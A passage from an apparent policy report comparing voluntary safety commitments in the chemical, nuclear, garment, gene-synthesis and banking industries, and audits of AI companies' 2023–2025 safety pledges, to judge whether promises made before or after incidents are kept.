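Accidents suit this method because companies cannot choose their timing, but other news can still distort the results. Barnett and King found 359 possible accidents in newspaper archives and could establish the essential facts for 123. They excluded Bhopal, 15 accidents that hurt nobody and 15 that coincided with other important company news, such as a change of leadership, leaving 92 accidents in the study.

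After Responsible Care began, the damage that accidents did to other companies nearly disappeared. Barnett and King found no significant tendency for this damage to fade with time since Bhopal, which is evidence against the explanation that investors had forgotten the disaster. There was also no clear sign that accidents at companies outside the programme mattered less, as they should have if investors had become calmer about chemicals in general.

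This success is hard to reconcile with the emissions studies unless reputation can change independently of conduct. Barnett and King credit the improvement to public outreach, which included thousands of plant tours by companies and millions spent on advertising by the association. After an accident, the association helped connect emergency crews with experts on the chemicals involved. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he no longer had his earlier fears about it. His confidence may have been partly justified if membership did prevent accidents, but a tour would probably have reassured him even if it did not.

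King and Lenox had anticipated that a trade association might improve its industry's reputation without reducing the industry's pollution. Overfishing hurts the people who fish directly, because the fish run out, but pollution hurts chemical companies mainly by damaging their industry's reputation. Their trade association can therefore serve them by improving that reputation alone. An AI industry body would face the same temptation, so a calmer public or a steadier share price after an AI incident would be poor evidence that the industry's safety commitments were working.

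### Early and late joiners

Climate Challenge was a voluntary agreement between the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry to reduce greenhouse gas emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality*, studied the companies that took part between 1995 and 2000. Early joiners were more likely to cooperate in substance, while late joiners were more likely to cooperate only symbolically. Delmas and Montes-Sancho attribute the difference to different institutional pressures on the two groups. A working-paper version of the paper describes symbolic cooperation as a form of free riding that may endanger the whole agreement.

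"Early" in the Climate Challenge result means soon after the programme opened, so the result does not prove that promises made before an incident are more reliable than promises made after one. A company that signed the White House's Joint Commitment on 29 September 2026 was as early as possible in this sense, although the Hugging Face intrusion had already happened. If the result applies to AI at all, it is a reason to watch companies that sign an agreement once it has become popular.

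The result may not even hold for other voluntary programmes. King and Lenox compared the founding members of Responsible Care with companies that joined between 1991 and 1996, and found little difference. Both groups tended to be large and to pollute more than similar firms. A well-known name made a company more likely to be a founding member, but did not clearly affect whether it joined later. Perhaps the kind of company that joined changed less because the trade association offered members many benefits besides the programme.

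Neither comparison tests whether a promise made before an incident works better than one made after it. Every American member of Responsible Care joined after Bhopal, and no comparable incident occurred while companies were joining Climate Challenge. A proper test would need similar companies that adopted the same standard, some before a disaster and some after, but disasters tend to change the standard too.

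### Conditions that recur and points of dispute

The most consistent condition for success is pressure from someone who can penalise companies. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation in the US nuclear industry, which was backed by a federal regulator that could shut down a plant. Short and Toffel studied facilities under the Clean Air Act and found better follow-through where regulators watched closely. They conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement. They see it as a way to use companies' existing sense of obligation, which is of little help when a company has none.

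A voluntary programme can also make a regulator more effective. Foster and Gutierrez found that the Mexican authorities seemed to use certificates to sort plants, and that the programme led to more and better-targeted inspections. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) explain that a company with a certificate could in effect delay an inspection and any fines. They contrast such arrangements with programmes that an industry starts to improve its image, often after an environmental disaster, such as Responsible Care. An incident may therefore prompt an industry to create a programme without giving anyone the power to make it work.

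Researchers disagree about whether voluntary programmes can reform the worst performers. Short and Toffel's finding about facilities with poor compliance records suggests that they cannot. The early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study offers slight evidence that they can, since the programme's effect on pollution was more favourable at plants that had polluted more. Both findings can be true. A plant may pollute heavily because of what it makes and still obey the law, whereas a record of violations is better evidence of how a plant is run. By the same reasoning, broken promises by an AI company would be a more worrying sign than its having dangerous technology.

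The value of outside audits is also in dispute. Certification under Responsible Care followed the model of ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. In a 2013 review, Vidovic and colleagues identify two studies of ISO 14001 as the most systematic. Both found that certified plants reduced pollution more than others did, but another study found no link between certification and lower emissions. The positive results may differ from those for Responsible Care because companies chose ISO certification, whereas the chemical association imposed audits on members who had joined for other reasons. Companies that volunteer for an audit may be more willing to act on it, or the studies may not have removed every selection effect.

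Even studies of the same programme can reach opposite conclusions. In the 33/50 Program, which ended in 1995, the EPA asked companies to reduce their releases of certain toxic chemicals. The 2013 review lists several studies that found voluntary programmes such as this one quite effective, and others that found no such benefit from 33/50. Vidovic and colleagues also point out that most of the evidence comes from the 1990s and from programmes that have since ended or changed.

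All of this research depended on unusually good public records. King and Lenox describe the American chemical industry as one of the most closely measured in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. A similar study of AI commitments would need comparable safety figures from developers that had made a commitment and from those that had not.

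## Industry histories before and after disasters

Histories of single industries cannot isolate the effect of timing, because each industry wrote its own standard, but they show more fully than statistics why companies kept or broke their promises. Nuclear power companies and clothing brands made the promises described here after a disaster, while gene-synthesis companies and investment banks made theirs before one. For each industry, the main questions are what the companies promised, who checked, what penalties they faced for a breach, and what happened afterward.

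### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) traces INPO to the advice of a panel President Carter set up. INPO's founders gave a slightly different account to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. According to the commission's transcript, they said many in the industry had seen the need for such a body by April and May 1979, because they had "equated safety with compliance with regulation". The panel did not report until October, so the industry may have had the idea first and then found it hard to drop.

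The companies had a lot of money at stake. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, counts 237 plants ordered between 1965 and 1978 and 97 cancelled, with billions of dollars lost. Ellis also describes a severe loss of public trust after the accident.

Members promise to meet INPO's performance objectives and to let its inspectors in. They help draft the standards, but INPO has the final say, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research centre. The slides describe intrusive inspections by teams that include staff from other companies' plants. In a blog post, Devanney attributes INPO's success largely to these inspectors, who were experienced plant operators and knew where to look for problems.

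INPO also makes sure that its findings reach chief executives. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where they see the industry's plants ranked from best to worst. An executive who might have ignored an engineer's report has to face the results in front of peers who could suffer if his plant fails. Privacy probably makes companies more candid, but it also leaves outsiders unable to judge the inspections.

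Insurance gives each company another reason to care about the others' plants. A nuclear accident could cost far more than the company responsible is worth, which, as Reddy points out, weakens that company's motive to prevent the worst damage. A company worth $2 billion loses $2 billion whether the damage is $5 billion or $10 billion. But under the Price-Anderson Act, all the operators must contribute if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. Suppose 50 operators would split a $5 billion bill equally, at $100 million each. An inspection that reduced the yearly chance of such an accident by one in 1,000 would be worth $100,000 a year to each operator and $5 million a year to the group.

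Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Plants therefore have little practical choice about joining, although the law doesn't require it. According to the NRC, every organisation legally responsible for running or building a commercial US nuclear plant has belonged continuously since INPO began.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the best-known example of how INPO and the NRC worked together. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner, Philadelphia Electric, to change its management, and the company's top executives left the following year. Peer pressure became much more effective once the company had ignored it and lost the use of its reactors.

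*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the best-known account of INPO, credits self-regulation with a surprising transformation of nuclear safety. The title refers to the industry's belief that an accident at one plant would endanger every company. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says this belief led companies to support INPO and give it the authority to press individual members to change.

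American reactors' output rose from about 56 per cent of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 88 per cent in 2000. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* cites 1998 modelling from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The United States has had no accident on the scale of Three Mile Island since, but such accidents are too rare for their absence to prove much. There has also been at least one close call, in 2002, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining.

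It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The NRC tightened its own rules after 1979, and operators gained experience. In the 1990s, electricity markets opened to competition and a few companies bought many of the plants. Every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they could for Responsible Care. Companies also had a commercial reason to follow much of INPO's advice. An INPO official told E&E News that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

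INPO now has to persuade companies that did not experience the accident. Several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO says it has little communication with some new reactor companies, many of which are developing very small reactors. If these companies can get insurance and a licence without joining, they will be free riders.

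### Clothing factories after Rana Plaza

In April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing 1,134 people, most of them garment workers. The industry already had voluntary standards. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that two factories in the building had gone through audits under the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme of the Brussels organisation amfori. The industry had also received a warning in late 2012, when a fire at another Bangladeshi factory, Tazreen Fashion, killed 112 workers.

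Western companies responded to the collapse with two schemes. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, signed in May 2013, was a contract between clothing brands and trade unions. According to ISHN, a safety magazine, more than 155 brands and retailers joined, along with two international union federations and their local affiliates. In July, 17 North American retailers announced the company-led Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* lists H&M and Primark among the Accord's members, and Walmart and Gap among the Alliance's.

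Both schemes sent independent inspectors to all the Bangladeshi factories that supplied their members and enforced plans for repairs, according to a comparison on LSE Blogs. A factory that refused to make repairs could not keep supplying member companies, according to the international development news organisation Devex. This was a much heavier penalty than losing a single customer, because the factory's owner could not switch to another brand in the same scheme.

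The Accord and the Alliance differed mainly in what happened if a brand broke its promise. Unions could take an Accord member to binding arbitration, and in 2016 they did so against two brands. Both settled, one for $2.3 million. The Alliance gave unions no comparable power. Labour groups criticised the Alliance for being less stringent and for lacking a legally binding commitment to pay for improvements, according to the encyclopedia article *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh*. The Accord also published its inspection reports, including photographs of cracked columns and locked fire exits, so people outside the scheme could see what needed fixing.

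The Accord's engineers inspected more than 2,000 factories and identified more than 150,000 hazards, or about 75 per factory. Repairs took much longer than inspections. After four years, only 79 factories under the two schemes had passed their final inspection, according to NYU Stern (2017). That figure understates progress, because a factory that had fixed all but one of its hazards would not have passed. Hepburn (2017), a student thesis, found significant progress on electrical and fire safety, but assessing the risk of another building collapse would require separate figures for structural repairs.

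Deaths in Bangladeshi garment factories appear to have fallen sharply. Devex, citing the labour rights group Clean Clothes Campaign, reports that fires killed 414 workers between 2006 and 2009, about 100 a year. In roughly five years after Rana Plaza, safety failures killed about 40, or eight a year. The first figure counts deaths from fires and the second counts deaths from safety failures, so they are not quite comparable, and a single large fire could have changed either. They also cover the whole country, including factories outside both schemes. Still, the fall is large, and the inspections and repairs plausibly caused at least part of it.

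Both schemes followed the same disaster, so timing cannot explain any difference in their results. The contract is an obvious possible explanation, but the schemes also had different members and different groups of factories, and some factories supplied members of both. The figures for deaths and completed repairs do not separate the schemes, so they cannot show that the binding one made factories safer. NYU credits both with improving conditions in many factories but warns that neither was a panacea.

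The Accord has outlasted the Alliance. Both began as five-year commitments due to expire in 2018. The Alliance closed that year, but the Accord's members and unions negotiated a series of successors. These include a legally binding agreement for Bangladesh reached in November 2023, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. A commitment made during a crisis can evidently last a decade. This one had the support of unions, whose members still worked in the factories after the public had lost interest.

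### Gene synthesis before a disaster

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, mostly for laboratories that use it in research and medicine. A few possible orders could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin. Companies can reduce this risk by screening orders: comparing the requested DNA with known dangerous sequences and checking that the customer has a legitimate use.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders began after a series of warnings. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts with a 2002 experiment in which scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006, a Guardian reporter bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA, chosen to minimize the hazard, to show how weak the controls were. That summer, seven companies formed a consortium because they wanted good regulation in place before anything bad happened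 and wanted to influence it. A 2004 law against making smallpox virus was so broad that companies feared committing a serious crime by filling an ordinary order. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

Companies then disagreed about how strict screening should be. In 2009, a mostly German trade group was finishing a code that required human experts to review worrying orders. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic method, starting what *Nature* called a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method was less effective than what many companies were already doing, and its backers withdrew it by September. In November, the same two manufacturers joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose rules closely resembled the stricter code.

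This supports the argument that companies risk a backlash if they choose a visibly laxer standard. It happened without a disaster, in a small industry where experts could understand both proposals and the companies cared what those experts thought. The outcome might have been different if the only people able to tell the proposals apart had worked for the companies.

The IGSC's members promised to screen every gene order and the customer placing it, keep records and report suspicious requests. The US government published draft voluntary guidance eight days after the IGSC's launch and a final version in 2010. Some in the industry thought the guidance was less strict than their existing practices. Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report that found voluntary compliance was widespread.

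Compliance was pervasive, but not necessarily universal or done well. For *Screening State of Play* (2024), Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies and other organisations in late 2023 and found wide variation in how they screened orders and tested their own systems. Many lacked clear procedures for reporting a suspicious order to the police. The researchers had approached 56 organisations, and most of those that took part belonged to the IGSC. If careful companies were more willing to talk, practice across the industry was probably worse.

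Claims about coverage also depend on whether one counts capacity or companies. ATUM's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, the IGSC's founding announcement, put the five founders' share of world capacity at about 80 per cent. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, also uses 80 per cent, but as a target for the share of companies that should screen. IFP counts roughly 200 providers today, so five companies would be 2.5 per cent. Share of capacity is a good measure of how much ordinary business the standard covers. The number of companies outside it matters more for security, because a small company can do as much harm as a large one by filling the wrong order.

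IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary measures did not achieve enough coverage or good enough screening. It says this is because a company that screens has to pay staff and accept delays, while the public gets most of the benefit. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that there is no agreed way to verify that a company screens effectively. A company that screens less carefully can therefore charge slightly less, with little risk that its customers will find out.

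Only part of the voluntary system has become government policy. A 2023 executive order told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screened, but a new administration set that requirement aside in 2025. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy from certified suppliers, whose screening tools must pass government tests. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover buyers who use only private money. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes similar unevenness between countries, some of which have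 no screening policy.

Many companies want the law to go further. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that major American manufacturers have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, and scientists and AI developers expressed similar support in an open letter in GEN, a biotechnology publication. This is the opposite of pre-emption, but it makes commercial sense because a company that already pays for screening loses little from a law and gains if its competitors have to pay too. The early promise seems to have given these companies a commercial interest in regulation.

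IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. Screening may have helped, but few people may have tried, and those who did may have failed for other reasons. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists biosecurity-related incidents among the sources of political support for stronger rules, alongside backing from industry and both parties. So smaller incidents have influenced policy even without a disaster.

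### Investment banks before the 2008 crisis

In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, created the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme for large investment banks. The SEC already regulated their brokerage businesses, but not the parent companies that owned them. A bank that joined agreed to let the SEC supervise the whole group. The commitment was voluntary because no law required a bank to join, but it was unusual because a government agency wrote the rules and checked compliance.

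The SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008) gives two reasons the banks volunteered. The European Union was going to restrict their European operations unless a regulator at home supervised the whole group. Joining also let them use their own mathematical models, instead of the SEC's standard rule, to calculate how much capital their brokerage businesses needed. In return, they promised to hold enough capital, keep enough cash or easily sold assets to survive a year without unsecured borrowing, document how they controlled risk, and let inspectors examine their books.

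The SEC directly supervised five groups: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. In March 2008, Bear Stearns ran out of cash and sold itself to JP Morgan with support from the Federal Reserve. By the end of September, Lehman had announced that it would file for bankruptcy, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC then ended its supervision programme. SEC Actions' *The Collapse of Bear Stearns And The SEC's Requests For Additional Authority* notes that the SEC had no investment bank holding companies left to supervise by that time.

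The inspector general found that Bear Stearns collapsed even though it had complied with the programme's capital and liquidity requirements. The programme did not limit leverage, which is how much a firm borrows relative to its own capital. A firm with $33 of assets for every dollar of capital is wiped out if the assets lose just over 3 per cent of their value. An auditor who checked only whether Bear Stearns kept its promises on capital and liquidity would have given it a good report.

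The SEC's staff also knew beforehand that Bear Stearns held a growing concentration of mortgage securities, beyond its own internal limits, that its leverage was high, and that the people checking its mortgage risks were too few and sometimes lacked expertise. They did not make the firm fix these problems. The inspector general found no record that they had discussed with Bear Stearns what would happen if the mortgage market froze while borrowers defaulted.

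Part of the problem was a shortage of staff. A team of three, drawn from an office of about 13 people, monitored each bank, and another seven people carried out inspections. The SEC approved four of the five groups before it had finished inspecting them. It also let the banks' internal auditors do critical work that the rules assigned to outside auditors. None of the programme's official criteria for success directly concerned the failure of a bank and the damage this would do to the financial system.

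The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work", according to American Banker's *SEC Ends Bank Program After Bear Stearns Report*. The inspector general's findings do not go that far. Most concern weak requirements and timid supervision, which could have had the same result in a compulsory programme. Cox had also been asking Congress for legal authority over investment banks, so blaming the lack of it helped his case. But he may have been partly right, because a supervisor without legal authority would find it hard to make a powerful bank sell profitable assets.

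The inspector general did not try to determine what caused the collapse, and says there is no specific evidence that any of these failings contributed directly to it. Better supervision might not have saved Bear Stearns from a market-wide panic. The programme still failed at its stated purpose, which included responding quickly to weaknesses that might endanger the broader financial system.

### The four histories compared

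| | Nuclear power | Clothing factories | Gene synthesis | Investment banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | After Three Mile Island, 1979 | After Rana Plaza, 2013 | Before any disaster, from 2009 | Before the 2008 crisis, from 2004 |
| **Promise** | Meet INPO's standards and accept inspection | Inspect suppliers and see that they make repairs | Screen orders and customers | Hold enough capital and cash, and accept supervision |
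| **Who checked** | Peer inspectors, alongside a federal regulator | Independent inspectors | Mostly the companies themselves | A small team at the SEC |
| **Cost of a breach** | Pressure from peers, trouble with insurance, possible closure | Factories lost customers; Accord brands faced arbitration | Little, until the funding rules of 2026 | Little in practice, even when staff saw warning signs |
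| **What followed** | Better performance, though other causes contributed | Repairs and fewer deaths; only the Accord continued | Wide but uneven adoption, then partial regulation | All five groups failed, sold themselves or changed regulator |

Promises made after a disaster had better results than those made before one. They also had stronger enforcement, and four cases are not enough to separate the effect of timing from the effect of enforcement. A disaster may persuade companies to accept inspectors and penalties they would otherwise refuse, in which case timing matters only through its effect on enforcement.

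The audits at Rana Plaza lend some support to this view. The clothing industry had a voluntary standard before the disaster and new ones afterwards, so the comparison is at least within the same industry. The new schemes were much better at finding structural dangers and getting factories to repair them. But they also had more money and public attention, and many of their members had just seen what inaction could lead to. Responsible Care also followed a disaster but had little enforcement for years, which is a reason not to give the disaster too much credit for the improvement.

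None of these histories includes an early promise with strong enforcement. The investment banks had an official supervisor, but it rarely made them do anything they didn't want to. Gene synthesis may soon provide a better example. From October 2027, suppliers that want federally funded customers will face government tests, and those customers will face penalties. If screening improves before any disaster involving synthetic DNA, that will be evidence that an industry can get effective enforcement without one.

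A scheme can also reward companies differently for joining and for doing what it requires. The investment banks gained easier capital rules and access to Europe as soon as they joined, and the SEC did little to reward further caution. A clothing factory, by contrast, had to continue making repairs to keep its customers. An AI company that won a government contract by signing a pledge would be more like the banks, unless the contract depended on later tests.

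### What famous cases leave out

People remember INPO because it seems to have worked, and the investment bank programme because it ended in a financial crisis. Studying only such cases distorts the comparison between early and late promises. Suppose that 20 industries adopt a safety standard early, and 15 of them never have a disaster. Historians of disasters will study only the other five, and may conclude that early standards always fail, even though some of the 15 standards may have prevented a disaster.

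Standards adopted after a disaster may be subject to the opposite bias, which makes them look more successful than they are. If 20 industries promise reform and 16 let the promise lapse within a few years, researchers and visiting officials will mostly study the four schemes that last. INPO became a model in this way. Claims Journal reports that the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill invited INPO officials to a meeting and considered a similar body for offshore drilling. The oil industry's trade association founded a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but people arguing for self-regulation rarely cite it.

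Listing cases before looking at their results would reduce the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* attempted this by rating possible cases for their similarity to AI development. It found seven that seemed somewhat similar, but left one out because there was too little information about it. It concludes that such self-governance efforts are rare, partly because powerful technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses are rare and governments developed many of them. Even a systematic list will favour well-documented cases over schemes that fade away after two years and leave few documents.

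RAND, an American research organisation, took another approach to studying the security of frontier AI. It examined seven sets of security rules from industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, along with interviews and published research. Such a sample is less likely to consist of extreme successes and failures. But it isn't limited to voluntary rules, so it is more useful for designing a standard than for estimating how often companies keep their promises.

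### Testing the Oxford paper on aviation and nuclear power

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025), a paper from the University of Oxford, draws four lessons for AI from aviation and four from nuclear power. It makes seven recommendations, five for industry consortia and two for national regulators. Its central claim is that voluntary initiatives can help govern frontier AI by using the expertise and resources of the companies that build it.

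Simpson and colleagues chose two industries in which consortia had been key to improving safety. That choice is sensible for learning how a successful consortium works, but it cannot show how often consortia succeed. A reader who knew only these two industries might overestimate the chance that an AI consortium would do as well. Both industries also have strong government regulators, so their record is better evidence for combining voluntary standards with regulation than for voluntary standards alone. William Reilly, who co-chaired the Deepwater Horizon commission, likewise told reporters that any new body for the oil industry would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

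The other histories mostly support the claim about expertise. Gene-synthesis companies developed workable screening before the government issued any guidance, and some were ahead of the guidance when it came. INPO's inspectors had first-hand knowledge of nuclear plants. The main counterexample is the investment bank programme, which relied on the banks' expertise by letting them use their own risk models and internal auditors. The people with the most knowledge worked for firms that were profiting from the risks. Expertise seems to help most when the experts have to answer to someone who would suffer from a mistake, as INPO's inspectors do when they visit another company's plant.

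When Simpson and colleagues wrote, there were two AI consortia: the Frontier Model Forum, founded by leading developers, and a US government consortium. Lawfare later described the Forum as lacking legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. INPO has no legal power to compel membership either, but nuclear operators need insurance and have a regulator that can close their plants. AI developers don't face either pressure in the same form. An accident at one developer could damage the reputation of the others, but they would not automatically have to pay part of the cost.

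AI researchers have begun to look beyond INPO to the rest of the nuclear system. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to borrow its liability and insurance rules, its systems for reporting accidents and near misses, and its requirement that operators show certain risks are below a set threshold. Ellis doubted that other industries could copy nuclear self-regulation, and subtitled his 2015 talk "Why Does It Work And Why Can't It Be Replicated?" If INPO works because of the insurance and regulation around it, AI companies could not expect the same results from copying only its inspections and closed meetings, which are the easiest parts to adopt.

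## Audits of AI pledges made from 2023 to 2025

AI companies made most of their joint safety pledges before the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, so the record of those pledges shows how companies treat promises they make in comparatively quiet years. Researchers have checked three: the 2023 White House commitments, the 2024 Seoul commitments, and a 2024 accord on elections. None carried a penalty for non-compliance, and the researchers had to rely mostly on what companies chose to disclose.

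### The eight White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises:

1. Test models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts try to make a model do harm.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
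3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders for reporting flaws.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models.
7. Give priority to research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy.
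8. Develop advanced AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of the promises were specific, such as the requirement that red-teaming consider whether a model could copy itself. Others were very broad, such as "protecting children". The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the industry's other best models at the time. A company whose models never exceeded that level could sign without having to test any. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most powerful model.

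### Scoring the 16 signatories

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored all 16 companies using only what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 results (about 76 per cent). The whole team then discussed each disagreement and settled on a score.

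The indicator on insider threats covered the companies' promise to run a programme to detect staff who might steal or leak model weights. A company earned the point if it published evidence of such a programme for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme. Nvidia and Salesforce sell services of this kind to customers, but scored zero because neither clearly stated that it used them to protect its own AI. OpenAI also scored zero. Its entry cites an article titled "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees", but outside reporting did not count as evidence.

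The average score was 52 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

These figures depend partly on how the researchers handled promises that did not apply to a company. Half of the companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, and they got all four points for watermarking by default. Palantir also got three default points for protecting weights, because it did not appear to develop frontier models. In the detailed tables, Palantir scored 47 per cent overall, but 30 per cent on the 23 indicators that applied to it. Because of Palantir's default points, the paper also gives a second average for weight security, of 23 per cent.

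Wang and colleagues scored one commitment more strictly than the pledge required. The White House text let companies either create a new reward scheme for reporting flaws or add AI to an existing one, but they gave a separate point for each. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta therefore got half marks even though they had done what they promised. If either kind of scheme earned full marks, the average for this commitment would rise from 34 to 50 per cent.

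A more basic limitation is that the scores measure public disclosure. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them. Companies have the best reason to withhold details about security, since a full account of how they guard their model weights could help a thief. Even so, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

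A yes-or-no score can also overstate what a company has done. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for rewarding reports of flaws. Yet a year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He said the wording on rewards was so vague that even a scheme excluding many problems with models arguably complied.

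Transformer also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. Meta disputed part of the criticism of its own testing. It acknowledged that it did not specifically test whether its models could copy themselves, but said it tested for autonomous hacking ability, a possible precursor.

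### Why early signatories scored higher

The companies that signed first had much better scores. The table gives averages by signing date, calculated from the detailed scores for each company.

| Signed | Companies | All indicators | Red-teaming | Protecting weights | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% | 57% | 38% | 76% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% | 21% | 13% | 61% |
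| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% | 0% | 0% | 14% |

Extra time does not explain much of the difference between the first two groups. Both had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and the July group had only a two-month head start. Apple had about five months, which may partly explain its low score.

The companies' size and role in the industry are a better explanation. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, less than the average September signatory, so signing early did not guarantee a high score. One company is thin evidence, but the scores for individual commitments support the same explanation. The July and September groups were fairly close on public reporting, which nearly any company can do, but much further apart on red-teaming and protecting weights, which matter most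 to companies that build powerful models. The September group's only points for protecting weights were those Palantir got by default.

Forum membership also raised scores directly, because it counted as evidence for two indicators on sharing information. This accounts for at most 7 percentage points of the 34-point gap between members and other companies.

The companies may not have chosen when to sign. The White House's announcement of the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), described the July signatories as seven "leading AI companies". If the government approached the most advanced developers first, the signing dates reflect its priorities more than the companies' eagerness. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better, which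 would be a selection effect. All 16 companies signed before the Hugging Face intrusion, so their scores cannot show whether a promise made before an incident is more reliable than one made afterwards.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments included a promise that was much easier to check. In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. According to ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the text let companies change their approach as the science developed, as long as they explained the change publicly.

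A month after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They were 10 of the original 16 signatories and two of the four that joined later, Magic and Nvidia. These numbers are too small to show that early signatories were more reliable. Some late joiners may also have had very little time to publish a framework, because the UK government was still adding names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025.

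Between 11 and 14 of the 20 companies complied, depending on how one counts xAI, IBM and Samsung. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, included xAI's framework although it was only a draft. It listed IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing AI governance and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on devices.

METR counted nothing published by the other six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It still listed the same six in December 2025. The deadline made their failure obvious but evidently did not put enough pressure on them to correct it. Only Inflection is American, so the others may have faced less scrutiny from the American researchers and journalists who follow AI safety most closely.

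### The 2024 election accord

In February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, 27 AI companies and social media platforms signed an accord against deceptive AI content in elections. They made eight pledges, including to develop tools such as watermarks, check their models for election risks, detect and respond to deceptive content, and be open with the public about their policies.

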